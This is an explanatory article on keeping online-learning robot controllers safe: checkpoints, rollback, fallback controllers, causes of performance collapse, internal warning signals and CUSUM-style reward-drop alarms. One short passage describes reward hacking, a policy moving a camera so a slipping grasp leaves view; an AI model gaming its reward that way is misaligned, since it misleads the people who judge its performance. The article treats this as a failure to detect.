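# Checkpoint rollback and safe fallbacks for controllers that keep learning

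## Learned controllers, checkpoints and fallbacks

A learned controller steers a machine or computer system using a rule produced by training, whereas a conventional controller uses a rule written by an engineer. Training normally ends before the controller goes into use. According to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), most robots that use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, still learn entirely in a simulator or from a fixed set of recordings. Some controllers keep learning while they operate, which engineers call online learning. This is attractive because simulators are never quite accurate and machines change as batteries run down and joints wear. But a controller that keeps learning can also get worse during operation, sometimes suddenly.

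Engineers save copies of the controller as it learns, called checkpoints. If a new version does badly, they can restore an old one, which is called a rollback. They can also keep a separate, usually simpler controller that they trust, called the fallback controller, ready to take over while the machine is running. The hard part is knowing which of these a given problem calls for, and whether the old version can still be trusted.

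### A robot learning to walk

A two-legged robot, for example, has to walk forward at half a metre per second. Fifty times a second, a computer reads the robot's sensors (joint angles, joint speeds, tilt, acceleration) and feeds the readings to a neural network, which outputs target positions for the leg joints. The motors move the legs, the sensor readings change, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is the control loop, and each pass through it is a control step, which here lasts 20 milliseconds. The rule that turns readings into joint targets is the policy. The policy's behaviour depends on the network's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

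After every step, the software computes a number called the *reward*, which is high when the robot keeps to the commanded speed and includes a penalty for falling. One run of the task, called an *episode*, lasts 12 seconds, or 600 steps, unless the robot falls first. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, $G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{600}$, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise it.

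These figures come from *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), which trained two models of humanoid robot in simulation to walk within 14 minutes' worth of experience. Unlike in *STRIDE*, the robot in the example runs the same policy for 30 episodes before the learning algorithm updates it. That is 18,000 control steps, or six minutes of walking, if every episode runs to full length. Real systems vary a good deal in how often they update. *STRIDE* makes two small learning steps for every control step, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) updated a real four-legged robot's policy after every ten runs, or 4,000 steps, in two of its three tasks.

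A return alone does not show which of the 600 actions earned it. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the *value function* or *critic*, to predict how much reward will follow an action. For an action $a$ in a situation $s$, the critic estimates

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,\right],$$

the average reward to come if the robot takes that action and then follows its policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

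Both networks learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. Each entry records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Reusing old steps saves robot time, often by a factor of ten or so, according to As and colleagues. It also means that a checkpoint usually has to hold more than the policy's weights, because resuming learning also requires the critic and the learning algorithm's internal state.

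### Why learning at work is risky

The robot's policy generates its own training data, whereas a network that learns to sort photographs sees the same photographs however well it is doing. Suppose an update leaves the robot with a shuffle that tips it over after two seconds. The next 30 episodes then yield one minute of stumbling instead of six minutes of walking, and the following update has to use that data. *Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019), an early paper on rollback, described how a learner that is improving keeps supplying itself with useful data, but after a drop in performance the new data may be too poor for a quick recovery.

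*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) covers policies that first learned from recordings and then went online without them. In its experiments, training the policy to imitate its own early runs made its behaviour steadily less varied. The critic then lost much of its ability to tell promising situations from poor ones. The imitation objective never acted on the critic directly, so the harm could only have come through the data that the policy collected.

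A controller that starts with a good policy can still get much worse as it keeps learning. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) compared several algorithms that continue training an existing policy, and none fully prevented severe losses in performance when that policy was near-optimal. Performance seemed to drop more with better starting policies, though it also had further to drop.

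On hardware, bad episodes waste more than data. The simulated humanoids in *STRIDE* each fell about 440 times while learning to walk steadily. Simulated falls are harmless, but every fall on a real robot requires a reset and wears the machine. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a real 12-kilogram quadruped and counted between 6 and 43 falls per training run. With their preferred algorithm, eight minutes of learning to walk forward took 17 to 30 minutes once resets, safety stops and a final evaluation were included.

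### What "the reward diverges" can mean

Engineers who watch such a run go wrong may say that the reward has diverged. That phrase can describe different problems, and it matters which one they have.

When people say a controller has got worse, they most often mean that its return has fallen. For example, a robot that used to finish its episodes no longer does. A large and lasting fall is called a *collapse*, and other measures can miss it completely. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) examined controllers built on a world model, a network that predicts what will follow an action. Five of eight training runs with identical code collapsed, even though validation loss, the model's prediction error on data held back from training, kept improving throughout. One run collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

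"Diverges" can also mean that the critic's estimates grow without bound. This is the only use that matches the mathematical sense of the word. The critic trains towards a target that contains its own prediction for the next step, $y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, so an overestimate can feed the next overestimate. There is a simple sanity check. If the reward never exceeds $r_{\max}$ per step, no true value can exceed

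$$r_{\max}\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a maximum reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so a critic that outputs 5,000 is wrong even if the robot is walking well. But inflated estimates often accompany falling returns. On a simulated race car, As and colleagues saw widespread overestimates develop as driving got worse.

The measured reward can also depart from what the designers want, in which case the return may look excellent while the behavior is wrong. The quadruped in *Gait in Eight* earned reward according to its estimated speed, which read systematically low because the robot had no foot-contact sensors. A policy whose estimated speed matched the target would therefore have been walking too fast. That gap is harmless, but a learning algorithm can exploit a larger one, which is called reward hacking. In *Toward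 Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robots that improve themselves, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a camera that moves so that a slipping grasp drops out of view. An alarm on the return would not go off in this case, and rolling back to the highest-scoring checkpoint might well restore the policy that exploits the reward most.

### Four responses to trouble

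When a robot's latest update has made it perform worse, or might have, engineers can respond in four ways. These responses act on different things and at very different speeds.

| Response | What it acts on | When it acts | Time scale for the walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the update (an *update gate*) | The choice between the current policy (the *incumbent*) and its proposed replacement (the *candidate*) | After the learning algorithm computes an update, before the candidate takes over | Once per update, about every 6 minutes |
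| Restrict the update's size | How far the candidate can move from the incumbent | While the learning algorithm computes the update | Once per update, about every 6 minutes |
| Restore earlier parameters (*rollback*) | The weights now in use | After enough poor episodes to show a decline | Several episodes, so minutes |
| Hand over control (*fallback controller*) | The commands that reach the motors | In the middle of an episode | One control step, 20 milliseconds |

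Rejecting an update is the only one of these measures that can keep a bad policy off the robot altogether, but the decision requires evidence about how the new policy will behave. A simulator may be wrong, old recordings may not cover what the new policy will do, and a trial on the robot exposes it to the policy before the decision is made.

Limiting the size of updates requires no testing and makes sudden disasters less likely, but small updates in a bad direction still add up. Dasagi and colleagues object that a limit that blocks large losses can also block large gains. They preferred to let the policy change freely and undo the changes that failed.

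Undoing a change that made the policy worse takes time, because someone first has to establish that it is worse. In *Ctrl-Z*, simulated robots alternated 30 episodes of training with 20 of evaluation. For the walking robot, 20 evaluation episodes would take four minutes, and a bad policy would control its legs throughout.

Now suppose the robot catches a toe three seconds into an episode and starts to fall. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a fall detector for a full-size humanoid and treated 100 milliseconds before impact as the least warning that a detector can reliably give, which is five control steps for the walking robot. Restoring last week's weights at this point does not help. The computer could perhaps load them in time, but last week's policy was judged on its walking, averaged over many episodes, and that is very little evidence of how it would control a robot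 that is already falling.

A controller made for the situation can help. When the *SafeFall* detector predicts an unavoidable fall, a separate policy trained only to land takes over, and it reduced peak contact forces by 68% compared with unprotected falls. The quadruped of Yang and colleagues switched earlier, while it was still in the fallback's recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. A recovery controller took over whenever, for instance, the body tilted more than about 15 degrees. The robot did not fall during 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or 29 minutes of learning a narrow-footed walk, and it fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery controller sometimes fails.

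But preventing a fall doesn't change the learned policy's weights, so when the policy regains control, it will trip in the same way. In the two-leg balancing task, the recovery controller controlled the robot for about 82% of the steps at the start of training and still controlled it for 67% at the end. This limited improvement came from updates to the learned policy. A robot that spends two thirds of its time in recovery is fairly safe, but it does little of its task.

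Neither a fallback nor a rollback repairs hardware. If a fall bent the robot's ankle, the fallback controller acted too late, and a rollback, as Luo and colleagues observe, restores only the state of the software. The restored policy will send the same commands as before to a leg that now moves differently. A robot that learns unsupervised for weeks probably needs both a fallback to protect it over the next half second and a gate or rollback to protect it over the next hour.

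### What makes a policy "known-good"

A rollback restores an earlier version of the policy, which engineers often call the known-good version. A policy is known-good if there is evidence that it performs acceptably under stated conditions. For the walking robot, the evidence might be that checkpoint 40 finished 29 of 30 episodes on a dry laboratory floor, with no load and the original ankle motors. If any of those conditions changes, the evidence may no longer apply, even though the file is the same.

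*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports tests of a legged robot whose policy had trained in simulation under deliberately varied physics, a method meant to make policies robust. In separate tests, the policy failed every trial with a 15-kilogram payload and every trial on a plastic sheet coated with oil. After further training using about 30 minutes of real-world data per condition, adapted policies succeeded in 80% of trials with the payload and 100% on the oil. Rolling back to the trusted original would have been the wrong move here. However, the evidence for the new policies is thin, since each percentage rests on five trials. A policy that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

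The choice of measurement matters as much as the number of trials. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) reports that continued updates to a policy that performs several manipulation tasks often destroy its competence at single tasks while the overall score still looks good. An engineer who picks a checkpoint by overall score could therefore choose one that has already lost the task the robot is needed for. Fall counts can also mislead. In *Gait in Eight*, the training run with the fewest falls, six, was an attempt to teach the quadruped to walk in any direction, and it ended with a policy that stood still.

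## Why performance collapses during learning

A controller's return can fall during learning because the critic's estimates become too high, one update changes the policy too much, a weakened policy collects poor data, or a network loses its ability to learn. These problems tend to trigger one another, so it is often hard to tell which one started a collapse.

### Inflated value estimates

The critic, as described earlier, trains towards a target that contains its own next prediction. For a critic that rates situations instead of single actions, this *temporal-difference target* is

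$$y = r + \gamma V(s').$$

$V(s)$ is the predicted reward to come from situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. *Bootstrapping* means using one estimate, $V(s')$, to correct another, $V(s)$. It lets the critic learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end, but any error in $V(s')$ passes into $V(s)$.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues use a small example from 1997 to show how such an error can grow. The critic has a single weight, $w$. It outputs $w$ for situation 1 and $2w$ for situation 2, which comes next. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0 and the correct weight is 0. Suppose the algorithm updates only the estimate for situation 1. With learning rate $\alpha$, each update gives

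$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w) = w\,[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bracket equals 1.098. Starting from $w = 1$, the target is 1.98, so the first update raises $w$ to 1.098. Because the estimate for situation 2 uses the same weight, it rises to 2.196, which raises the next target to 2.17.

| Updates so far | Estimate for situation 1 | Target | Error |
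|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 5.04 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 107 | 212 | 105 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 22,700 | 11,300 |

Here, each update increases the error by about 10% instead of reducing it. After 148 updates, the estimate exceeds one million, even though the environment gives no reward.

This requires three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto named the *deadly triad*: bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning. With function approximation, shared weights produce all the estimates, so correcting one disturbs others. In off-policy learning, the training data do not match what the current policy would encounter. If the algorithm updated situation 2 as often as the policy visited it, those updates would pull $w$ back to 0. A robot's replay buffer creates the same kind of mismatch because it is full of steps taken by older policies.

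Theory therefore allows estimates to grow without limit. To find out how often they do, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network, an algorithm known for learning Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games. As in the previous section's sanity check, no true value could exceed 100. With the plainest version of the algorithm, estimates exceeded that limit in 61% of runs. They often passed a million but usually came back below 100, and no run produced an undefined number. If the critic in the toy example gets a second adjustable weight, its estimates also grow at first and then settle at the correct value.

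A temporary blow-up in value estimates is different from unbounded divergence, which was the classic theoretical worry. Temporary blow-ups were still generally associated with poor scores, but in some runs agents played reasonably well with value estimates of around 1,000. This is possible because a policy only needs the critic to rank actions correctly, and a critic can do that even when its estimates are too high.

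The 2018 experiments also tested remedies that are now standard, such as computing the target with a separate, slowly updated copy of the critic. The most stable version, which also corrects for overestimation, exceeded the limit in only about 10% of runs. But later algorithms make more updates per step of experience, and this brought the problem back. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues gave a learner 1,000 random steps of experience and then up to 100,000 updates with no new data, and its value estimates exploded. The learner could recover, but only after a long time and many new samples. The explosion probably began when the critic overestimated actions missing from the data, nothing in the buffer corrected the error, and the optimiser's momentum amplified it. When Hussing and colleagues forced the policy to stay close to recorded actions,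 the estimates diverged much less.

### Updates that are too large

A critic that overestimates values does damage when the policy follows it, and a large update moves the policy further in the wrong direction. Many controllers learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was designed to prevent large updates. PPO divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, that sample stops pushing the policy further. For example, an action's probability could rise from 50% to 60% in one round.

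PPO tries to limit how much each update changes the policy, but its performance can still collapse. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. They attribute this to PPO applying the limit to each situation separately, even though all situations share the same weights. In a healthy network, different situations activate different combinations of neurons, so an update for one mostly leaves the others alone. As the network degrades, it represents different situations in increasingly similar ways. The limit then becomes less effective, because an update for situation $x$ also moves the policy in situation $y$, even if $y$ has already reached its limit.

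The optimiser can also produce large steps by itself. Most of these algorithms use Adam, which sets the size of each step as

$$\text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares. With the usual settings $m$ adapts in about 10 updates and $v$ in about 1,000. Suppose the gradients have been tiny for a long time and then jump to a higher level. For a while, Adam divides a large $m$ by a $\sqrt{v}$ that still reflects the tiny gradients. About ten updates after the jump, the steps are some 6.5 times as large as $\eta$, whereas steady gradients of any size give steps equal to $\eta$.

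If both averages adapt at the same rate, the step can never exceed $\eta$, but this limit isn't enough to keep learning stable. In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a PPO driver in a racing simulator improved for 600,000 steps and then suddenly became unstable. With equal averaging rates, it learned much faster but also collapsed very quickly. Moalla and colleagues found that equal rates kept networks healthier on Atari but did not prevent collapse.

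### Poor data and networks that stop learning

The previous section described how a stumbling robot supplies itself with poor data. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, show how little it can take to start this. They took 23 high-return checkpoints of a PPO controller and resumed training with a corrupted learning signal, so the algorithm randomly treated some better-than-expected actions as worse than expected, and vice versa. The simulated world stayed the same. Four of the 23 controllers lost at least half their return and another eight lost 30% to 50%. After the corruption stopped, at least one controller failed to recover in the remaining training time.

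Gathering more data before each update makes the learning signal less noisy, but it probably delays collapse more than it prevents it. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) found that larger batches postponed collapse without removing its cause, which was a gradual loss of *plasticity*, the network's ability to learn new things.

One common sign of lost plasticity is a growing share of dormant neurons, which output almost nothing whatever the input. Moalla and colleagues measured plasticity more directly by taking checkpoints and testing how well each could learn an arbitrary new task in a fixed number of updates. This ability declined during training and fell sharply around the collapse. By the end, nearly all the neurons in the policy's last hidden layer were dead, the network chose among actions in the same near-random way in every situation, and further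 training could not reverse this. Because the damage builds up long before the return falls, a checkpoint from just before the collapse may score well but collapse again soon after learning resumes.

McCutcheon and colleagues tested a way to keep networks plastic. In their main task, SlipperyAnt, a simulated ant-like robot runs for 400 million steps on a floor whose friction changes every 20 million steps, ranging from almost none to very high. They counted a collapse when the return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for at least 4 million steps. That drop is most of the range between good policies, which peaked at around 8,000, and the worst, which scored about −2,000. The time requirement excludes brief dips, such as those just after the friction changes.

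Earlier methods find the neurons that contribute least and replace their incoming weights with fresh random ones. This restores plasticity, but the abrupt change can itself destabilise the controller. Calibrated partial resets instead nudge every neuron a little, and nudge the least useful ones most. The algorithm scores each neuron by the size of the gradients on its incoming weights, divided by the average for its layer, to give a utility $u$. Every 1,000 updates, it replaces a fraction

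$$r = \rho \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{\kappa(u-1)}},\; 1\right)$$

of each incoming weight with a random starting value, and shrinks the outgoing weights by the same fraction. On SlipperyAnt, $\rho$ was 0.015 and $\kappa$ was 16. A neuron of average or below-average utility therefore moves 1.5% of the way back to a random start. One that is 10% above average moves 0.5%, and one that is 50% above average hardly moves at all. A neuron that stayed below average would lose half of its old weights after 46 resets, if learning did not rebuild them.

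The table shows average returns over the middle half of 15 training runs per method.

| Method | What it does to neurons | Peak return | Return after 400 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated partial resets | Small resets, largest for the least useful | 8,380 | 7,494 |
| Continual backpropagation | Full resets of the least useful | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| ReGraMa | Full resets of the least useful | 6,804 | 4,635 |
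| ReDo | Full resets of the least useful | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| Shrink and perturb | Small uniform changes to all | 7,812 | −341 |
| Adam alone | Nothing | 8,034 | −1,921 |

Plain Adam reached almost the highest peak but ended at the bottom of the scale, so a high peak does not indicate stability. Only partial resets had no collapses in all 15 runs. The definition of collapse does not seem to have favoured them. If anything, it is lenient towards methods with low peaks, since a method that never gets above 6,000 can hardly fall by 8,000. With a threshold of 4,000, partial resets still had no collapses, while plain Adam and each of the full-reset methods collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

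Even after fifteen runs without a collapse, the true collapse rate could still be up to about 18%. Partial resets also finished first on a humanoid version of the task, with 4,611 against 4,001 for ReGraMa, but the spreads overlapped. They made little difference on single tasks lasting 2 million steps, because plain Adam had not yet lost its plasticity. Partial resets look most useful for controllers that learn for a very long time under changing conditions.

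### Can internal signals give early warning?

If collapse builds up inside the networks, an alarm on internal signals might go off before the robot starts falling. The training software already computes most of these signals. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 training steps before the reward visibly breaks. The main indicator it recommends is entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices, which falls towards zero before a collapse. But the policies that Moalla and colleagues studied collapsed into *high* entropy, so an alarm for falling entropy would have missed them. Other signals can miss collapses too.

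Value estimates are the warning sign with the best evidence. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with unusually large critics and stopped any run whose critic loss or value estimates exploded. They measured how fast the estimates grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000 of an 80,000-step run. In pairs of runs, the one with faster early growth exploded first 78% of the time on a two-legged walker and 98% of the time on a four-legged robot. In the walker runs that later exploded, the estimates at step 15,000 typically still had to grow about 120-fold, so an alarm set near the level of an explosion would not have gone off by then. A much lower limit can work, because the size of the estimates at step 15,000 predicted explosions about as well as their growth did. A threshold on early growth correctly stopped 22 of 64 walker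 runs, wrongly stopped 6 and missed 9 that exploded.

However, this alarm predicts an exploding critic, not a falling return. In the walker runs, early growth had almost no relation to the best return. One simulated cheetah finished far below its best return without triggering the guard. In some of the four-legged runs, the critic's estimates rose into the tens of thousands and later fell more than tenfold without intervention. With a different learning algorithm, the forecast did no better than chance. The threshold also has to come from earlier runs of the same system, including runs that exploded, and an engineer with one robot is unlikely to have dozens of those.

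The same experiments cast doubt on using dormant neurons as an alarm. Cheetah critics with more than three quarters of their neurons dormant kept learning, and dormancy predicted explosions no better than chance. This does not necessarily contradict Moalla and colleagues, who mostly studied the policy network and a different algorithm. But it means a dormancy alarm that works for one design may be useless for another.

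**Gradient norms**, which measure the overall size of the gradients, can reveal an exploding critic, but they can also mislead. Because Adam rescales gradients, a modest gradient after a long quiet period can produce a large step. Very small gradients can also signal trouble. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that collapsed into giving nearly identical answers. The algorithm learned by comparing answers with each other, so it had nothing left to learn from. The gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, and an alarm with only an upper limit would have missed this drop.

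**Policy change** is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}\right],$$

which is zero when the old and new policies choose actions with the same probabilities. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it rose in PPO runs whose return declined, and stayed small when a cap on the size of the weights prevented the decline. Timing is the difficulty. A collapsed policy barely changes any more, so measures of policy change look normal again afterwards, as Moalla and colleagues observed with PPO's probability ratios. The collapsing language model showed the same pattern. Its KL divergence spiked to 0.74, nine times the maximum of the previous training round, and then sank to 0.055, the lowest final value of any round,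 while the model remained broken. An engineer who checks only the latest reading would see the healthiest number so far, so a KL alarm should stay on until someone resets it. KL divergence also cannot distinguish a large improvement from a large mistake.

Combining signals into an automatic response is difficult. Zhang and colleagues proposed slowing learning whenever the critic's prediction errors became erratic, but the trigger in the reported experiments was a fall in return. The controlled version finished ahead of plain PPO in 13 of 23 cases. If each method were equally likely to win each case, a result at least that good would occur about a third of the time.

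Validation loss has the most thorough evidence against it as a guide to performance. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* reports eight runs, five of which collapsed, that trained a world model on 872 recorded landings of a simulated spacecraft by human pilots. At each step, a planner used the model to simulate hundreds of 25-step action sequences and carried out the first action of the best one. The recordings never changed, so the collapses cannot be explained by the controller generating bad data and then training on it. In one run, the average return peaked at 153 and collapsed after the 380th pass through the data, while validation loss kept improving. Among five runs compared directly, the one with the worst late validation loss had by far the best return.

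The first version of the study proposed a better predictor, based on how much of the predicted reward depends on what the sensors can reveal. This predictor closely tracked the rise and fall of one run. On other runs, the relationship was sometimes reversed, and a detector fixed in advance caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm. The revised version withdraws the claim. It also screens 108 summaries of 27 internal measurements across 17 runs. The best summary had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, but testing that many candidates can produce such a correlation by chance. On 12 new runs, the correlation nearly disappeared.

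A likely reason is that these measurements used recorded situations, or short predicted continuations of them, whereas the controller has to handle the situations its own actions lead to. The model predicted a reward of about −80 for a recorded crash when given the observations of the crash itself, but only −7 to −10 when it had to predict the same crash 25 steps ahead. This weakness appeared in both healthy and collapsing runs, so it did not distinguish them either. The same limitation applies to measurements on a robot's replay buffer, although a buffer that keeps filling with new experience should miss less than a fixed set of recordings.

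The study recommends running the controller on the task for a small number of test episodes. When an internal alarm goes off on the walking robot, it is therefore better to pause learning and run test episodes than to roll back immediately. Test episodes are also noisy. The study's returns typically varied by 80 to 120 points between landings, so even an average over 20 landings had a standard error of roughly 18 to 27 points.

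## Detecting a fall in reward

Suppose the walking robot's policy earns a mean return of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 across episodes. An update lowers the mean to 90, and the next episode returns 88. Even without the update, the policy would score 88 or less in about one episode in nine, so this episode is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

Any alarm on the return has a *false alarm rate*, how often it goes off when no decline has occurred, and a *detection delay*, the time from the start of a decline to the alarm. Making the alarm more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. If the alarm triggers a rollback, a false alarm may discard useful learning, while a long delay leaves a bad policy in control for longer.

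The simplest alarm goes off when the latest return drops below a fixed threshold. If returns follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 85 would detect the fall to 90 after about three episodes, but it would also give a false alarm about every 15 episodes when the policy is healthy. Lowering the threshold to 70 would cut false alarms to one in 741 episodes, but detecting the fall would then take 44 episodes on average, or almost nine minutes of bad walking. Ten returns in a row near 88 would be strong evidence of a fall, but they wouldn't set off this alarm because none is below 70.

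An average over the last 20 episodes is much less noisy, with a standard deviation of 2.2. But just after a fall in reward, most of those episodes came before it, so the average drops slowly.

### Adding up small shortfalls

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and changes after every episode:

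$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{m - x_t}{s} - k\right).$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest return, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of a healthy policy's returns. The fraction measures how many standard deviations the latest return fell below the mean. The score $S_t$ rises only when this shortfall exceeds the allowance $k$. The maximum stops good episodes from lowering the score so far that it could hide a later fall. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$.

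With $m = 100$, $s = 10$ and $k = 0.5$, each episode adds $(95 - x_t)/10$ to the score. In the example below, $h = 5$ and the policy gets worse after episode 4.

| Episode | Return | Added to the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 88 | +0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 107 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 91 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 84 | +1.1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 103 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 88 | +0.7 | 1.4 |
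| 9 | 79 | +1.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 97 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 90 | +0.5 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 89 | +0.6 | 3.9 |
| 13 | 92 | +0.3 | 4.2 |
| 14 | 83 | +1.2 | 5.4 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off at the tenth episode after the fall. No return up to then was below 79, so a fixed threshold of 70 would not yet have detected the fall.

The usual choice for $k$ is half the fall that the engineer wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains this by the link between CUSUM and likelihood ratios. Write $z = (m - x)/s$ for the shortfall. If the mean has dropped by $\delta$ standard deviations, the logarithm of how much better the lower mean explains this return is

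$$\delta z - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 = \delta\left(z - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

Setting $k = \delta/2$ therefore makes CUSUM add up the evidence for a fall of size $\delta$. For a fall of one standard deviation, $\delta$ is 1, and a score of 5 means that the returns since the score was last zero are about 150 times as likely under the lower mean as under the original mean ($e^5 \approx 148$).

An alarm's *average run length* is the average number of episodes until it goes off. The CUSUM figures in the table below come from SAS, a statistics software company. The last column is calculated from the normal distribution for a fixed threshold of 69.3, which gives the same false alarm rate as the CUSUM.

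| Drop in mean return | Episodes to alarm, CUSUM | Episodes to alarm, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 931 | 931 |
| 5 points | 38 | 196 |
| 10 points | 10.4 | 52 |
| 20 points | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 30 points | 2.6 | 2.1 |

CUSUM detects the fall to 90 five times as fast as the fixed threshold does, but the threshold is slightly faster for a sudden large collapse. An engineer can run both, but this produces somewhat more false alarms. Guides such as the one for the statistics package JMP give 465 episodes between false alarms for the same CUSUM settings, but that figure is for a two-sided chart, which also goes off when the mean rises.

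A robot that walks around the clock completes 7,200 episodes a day, so one false alarm every 931 episodes would mean nearly eight a day. Raising $h$ makes false alarms much rarer and adds little delay. According to the SAS tables, raising $h$ from 4 to 5 to 6 lengthens the time between false alarms from 335 to 931 to 2,553 episodes, while the delay in detecting the 10-point fall grows only from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4 episodes. If this pattern continues, an $h$ of 9 would give about one false alarm a week and a delay of 18 episodes, which is less than four minutes.

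These figures hold only if the engineer knows $m$ and $s$ exactly. If the healthy mean is 97.5 but the engineer sets $m$ to 100, false alarms come every 142 episodes instead of every 931. An engineer who estimates $m$ from 30 episodes will set it at least 2.5 too high about one time in twelve.

The standard tables for $h$ also assume normally distributed returns, which a robot that sometimes falls does not produce. If 29 of 30 episodes scatter around 100 and the other ends in an early fall with a return of 20, that one episode adds 7.5 to the score and sets off the alarm by itself. For such a robot, the engineer has to set $h$ by replaying recorded healthy episodes instead of using the tables.

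### Using the rewards inside an episode

An alarm on returns gets one number every 12 seconds, although the robot computes 600 rewards in that time. CUSUM's run lengths hold only for independent measurements, and successive rewards are not independent. A robot that stumbles may earn low rewards for the next half second, or 25 steps, and CUSUM would count that stumble 25 times if it were fed the rewards one by one.

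Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how rewards within an episode depend on each other in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional cheetah that earns reward for running fast. Over 10,000 episodes with a fixed policy, rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. The correlation was stronger in some parts of the episode than in others, and the variance of the rewards changed throughout.

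They solved this by treating each episode as a single measurement with many components, because steps within an episode depend on each other while separate episodes are independent. They used recordings of the healthy policy to estimate the mean reward at every step, $\mu_0$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, which measures how strongly the rewards at each pair of steps vary together.

Suppose something then lowers the mean reward by the same amount at every step, which Greenberg and Mannor call uniform degradation. Their test computes

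$$s_{\text{unif}} = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} X,$$

where $X$ lists the recent rewards in order, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. It declares a decline if the result is below a threshold. The formula is a weighted sum of the rewards, whereas the ordinary return gives every step a weight of 1.

An episode with just two steps shows why the weights matter. Let the first reward have a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100, with no correlation between them. The inverse matrix then gives them weights of 1 and 0.01. If both rewards fall by $\varepsilon$, the ordinary return falls by $2\varepsilon$, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall amounts to $0.2\varepsilon$ standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by $1.01\varepsilon$ and has a standard deviation of about 1, so the fall amounts to $1.0\varepsilon$ standard deviations. This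 makes the weighted sum five times as sensitive. Because noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, an alarm on the ordinary return would need about 25 times as many episodes to do equally well. For an episode of $T$ steps, this ratio is

$$G^2 = \frac{V_{\text{return}} \cdot V_{\text{weighted}}}{T^2},$$

where $V_{\text{return}}$ is the variance of the ordinary return over one episode and $V_{\text{weighted}}$ is the variance of the weighted sum. The ratio is never less than 1.

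Greenberg and Mannor proved that if rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution with known mean and covariance, no test with the same false alarm probability detects a uniform decline more often than theirs. Real rewards are rarely normal, but even without normality, the weighted sum detects a uniform decline at least as often as the plain mean does over many episodes.

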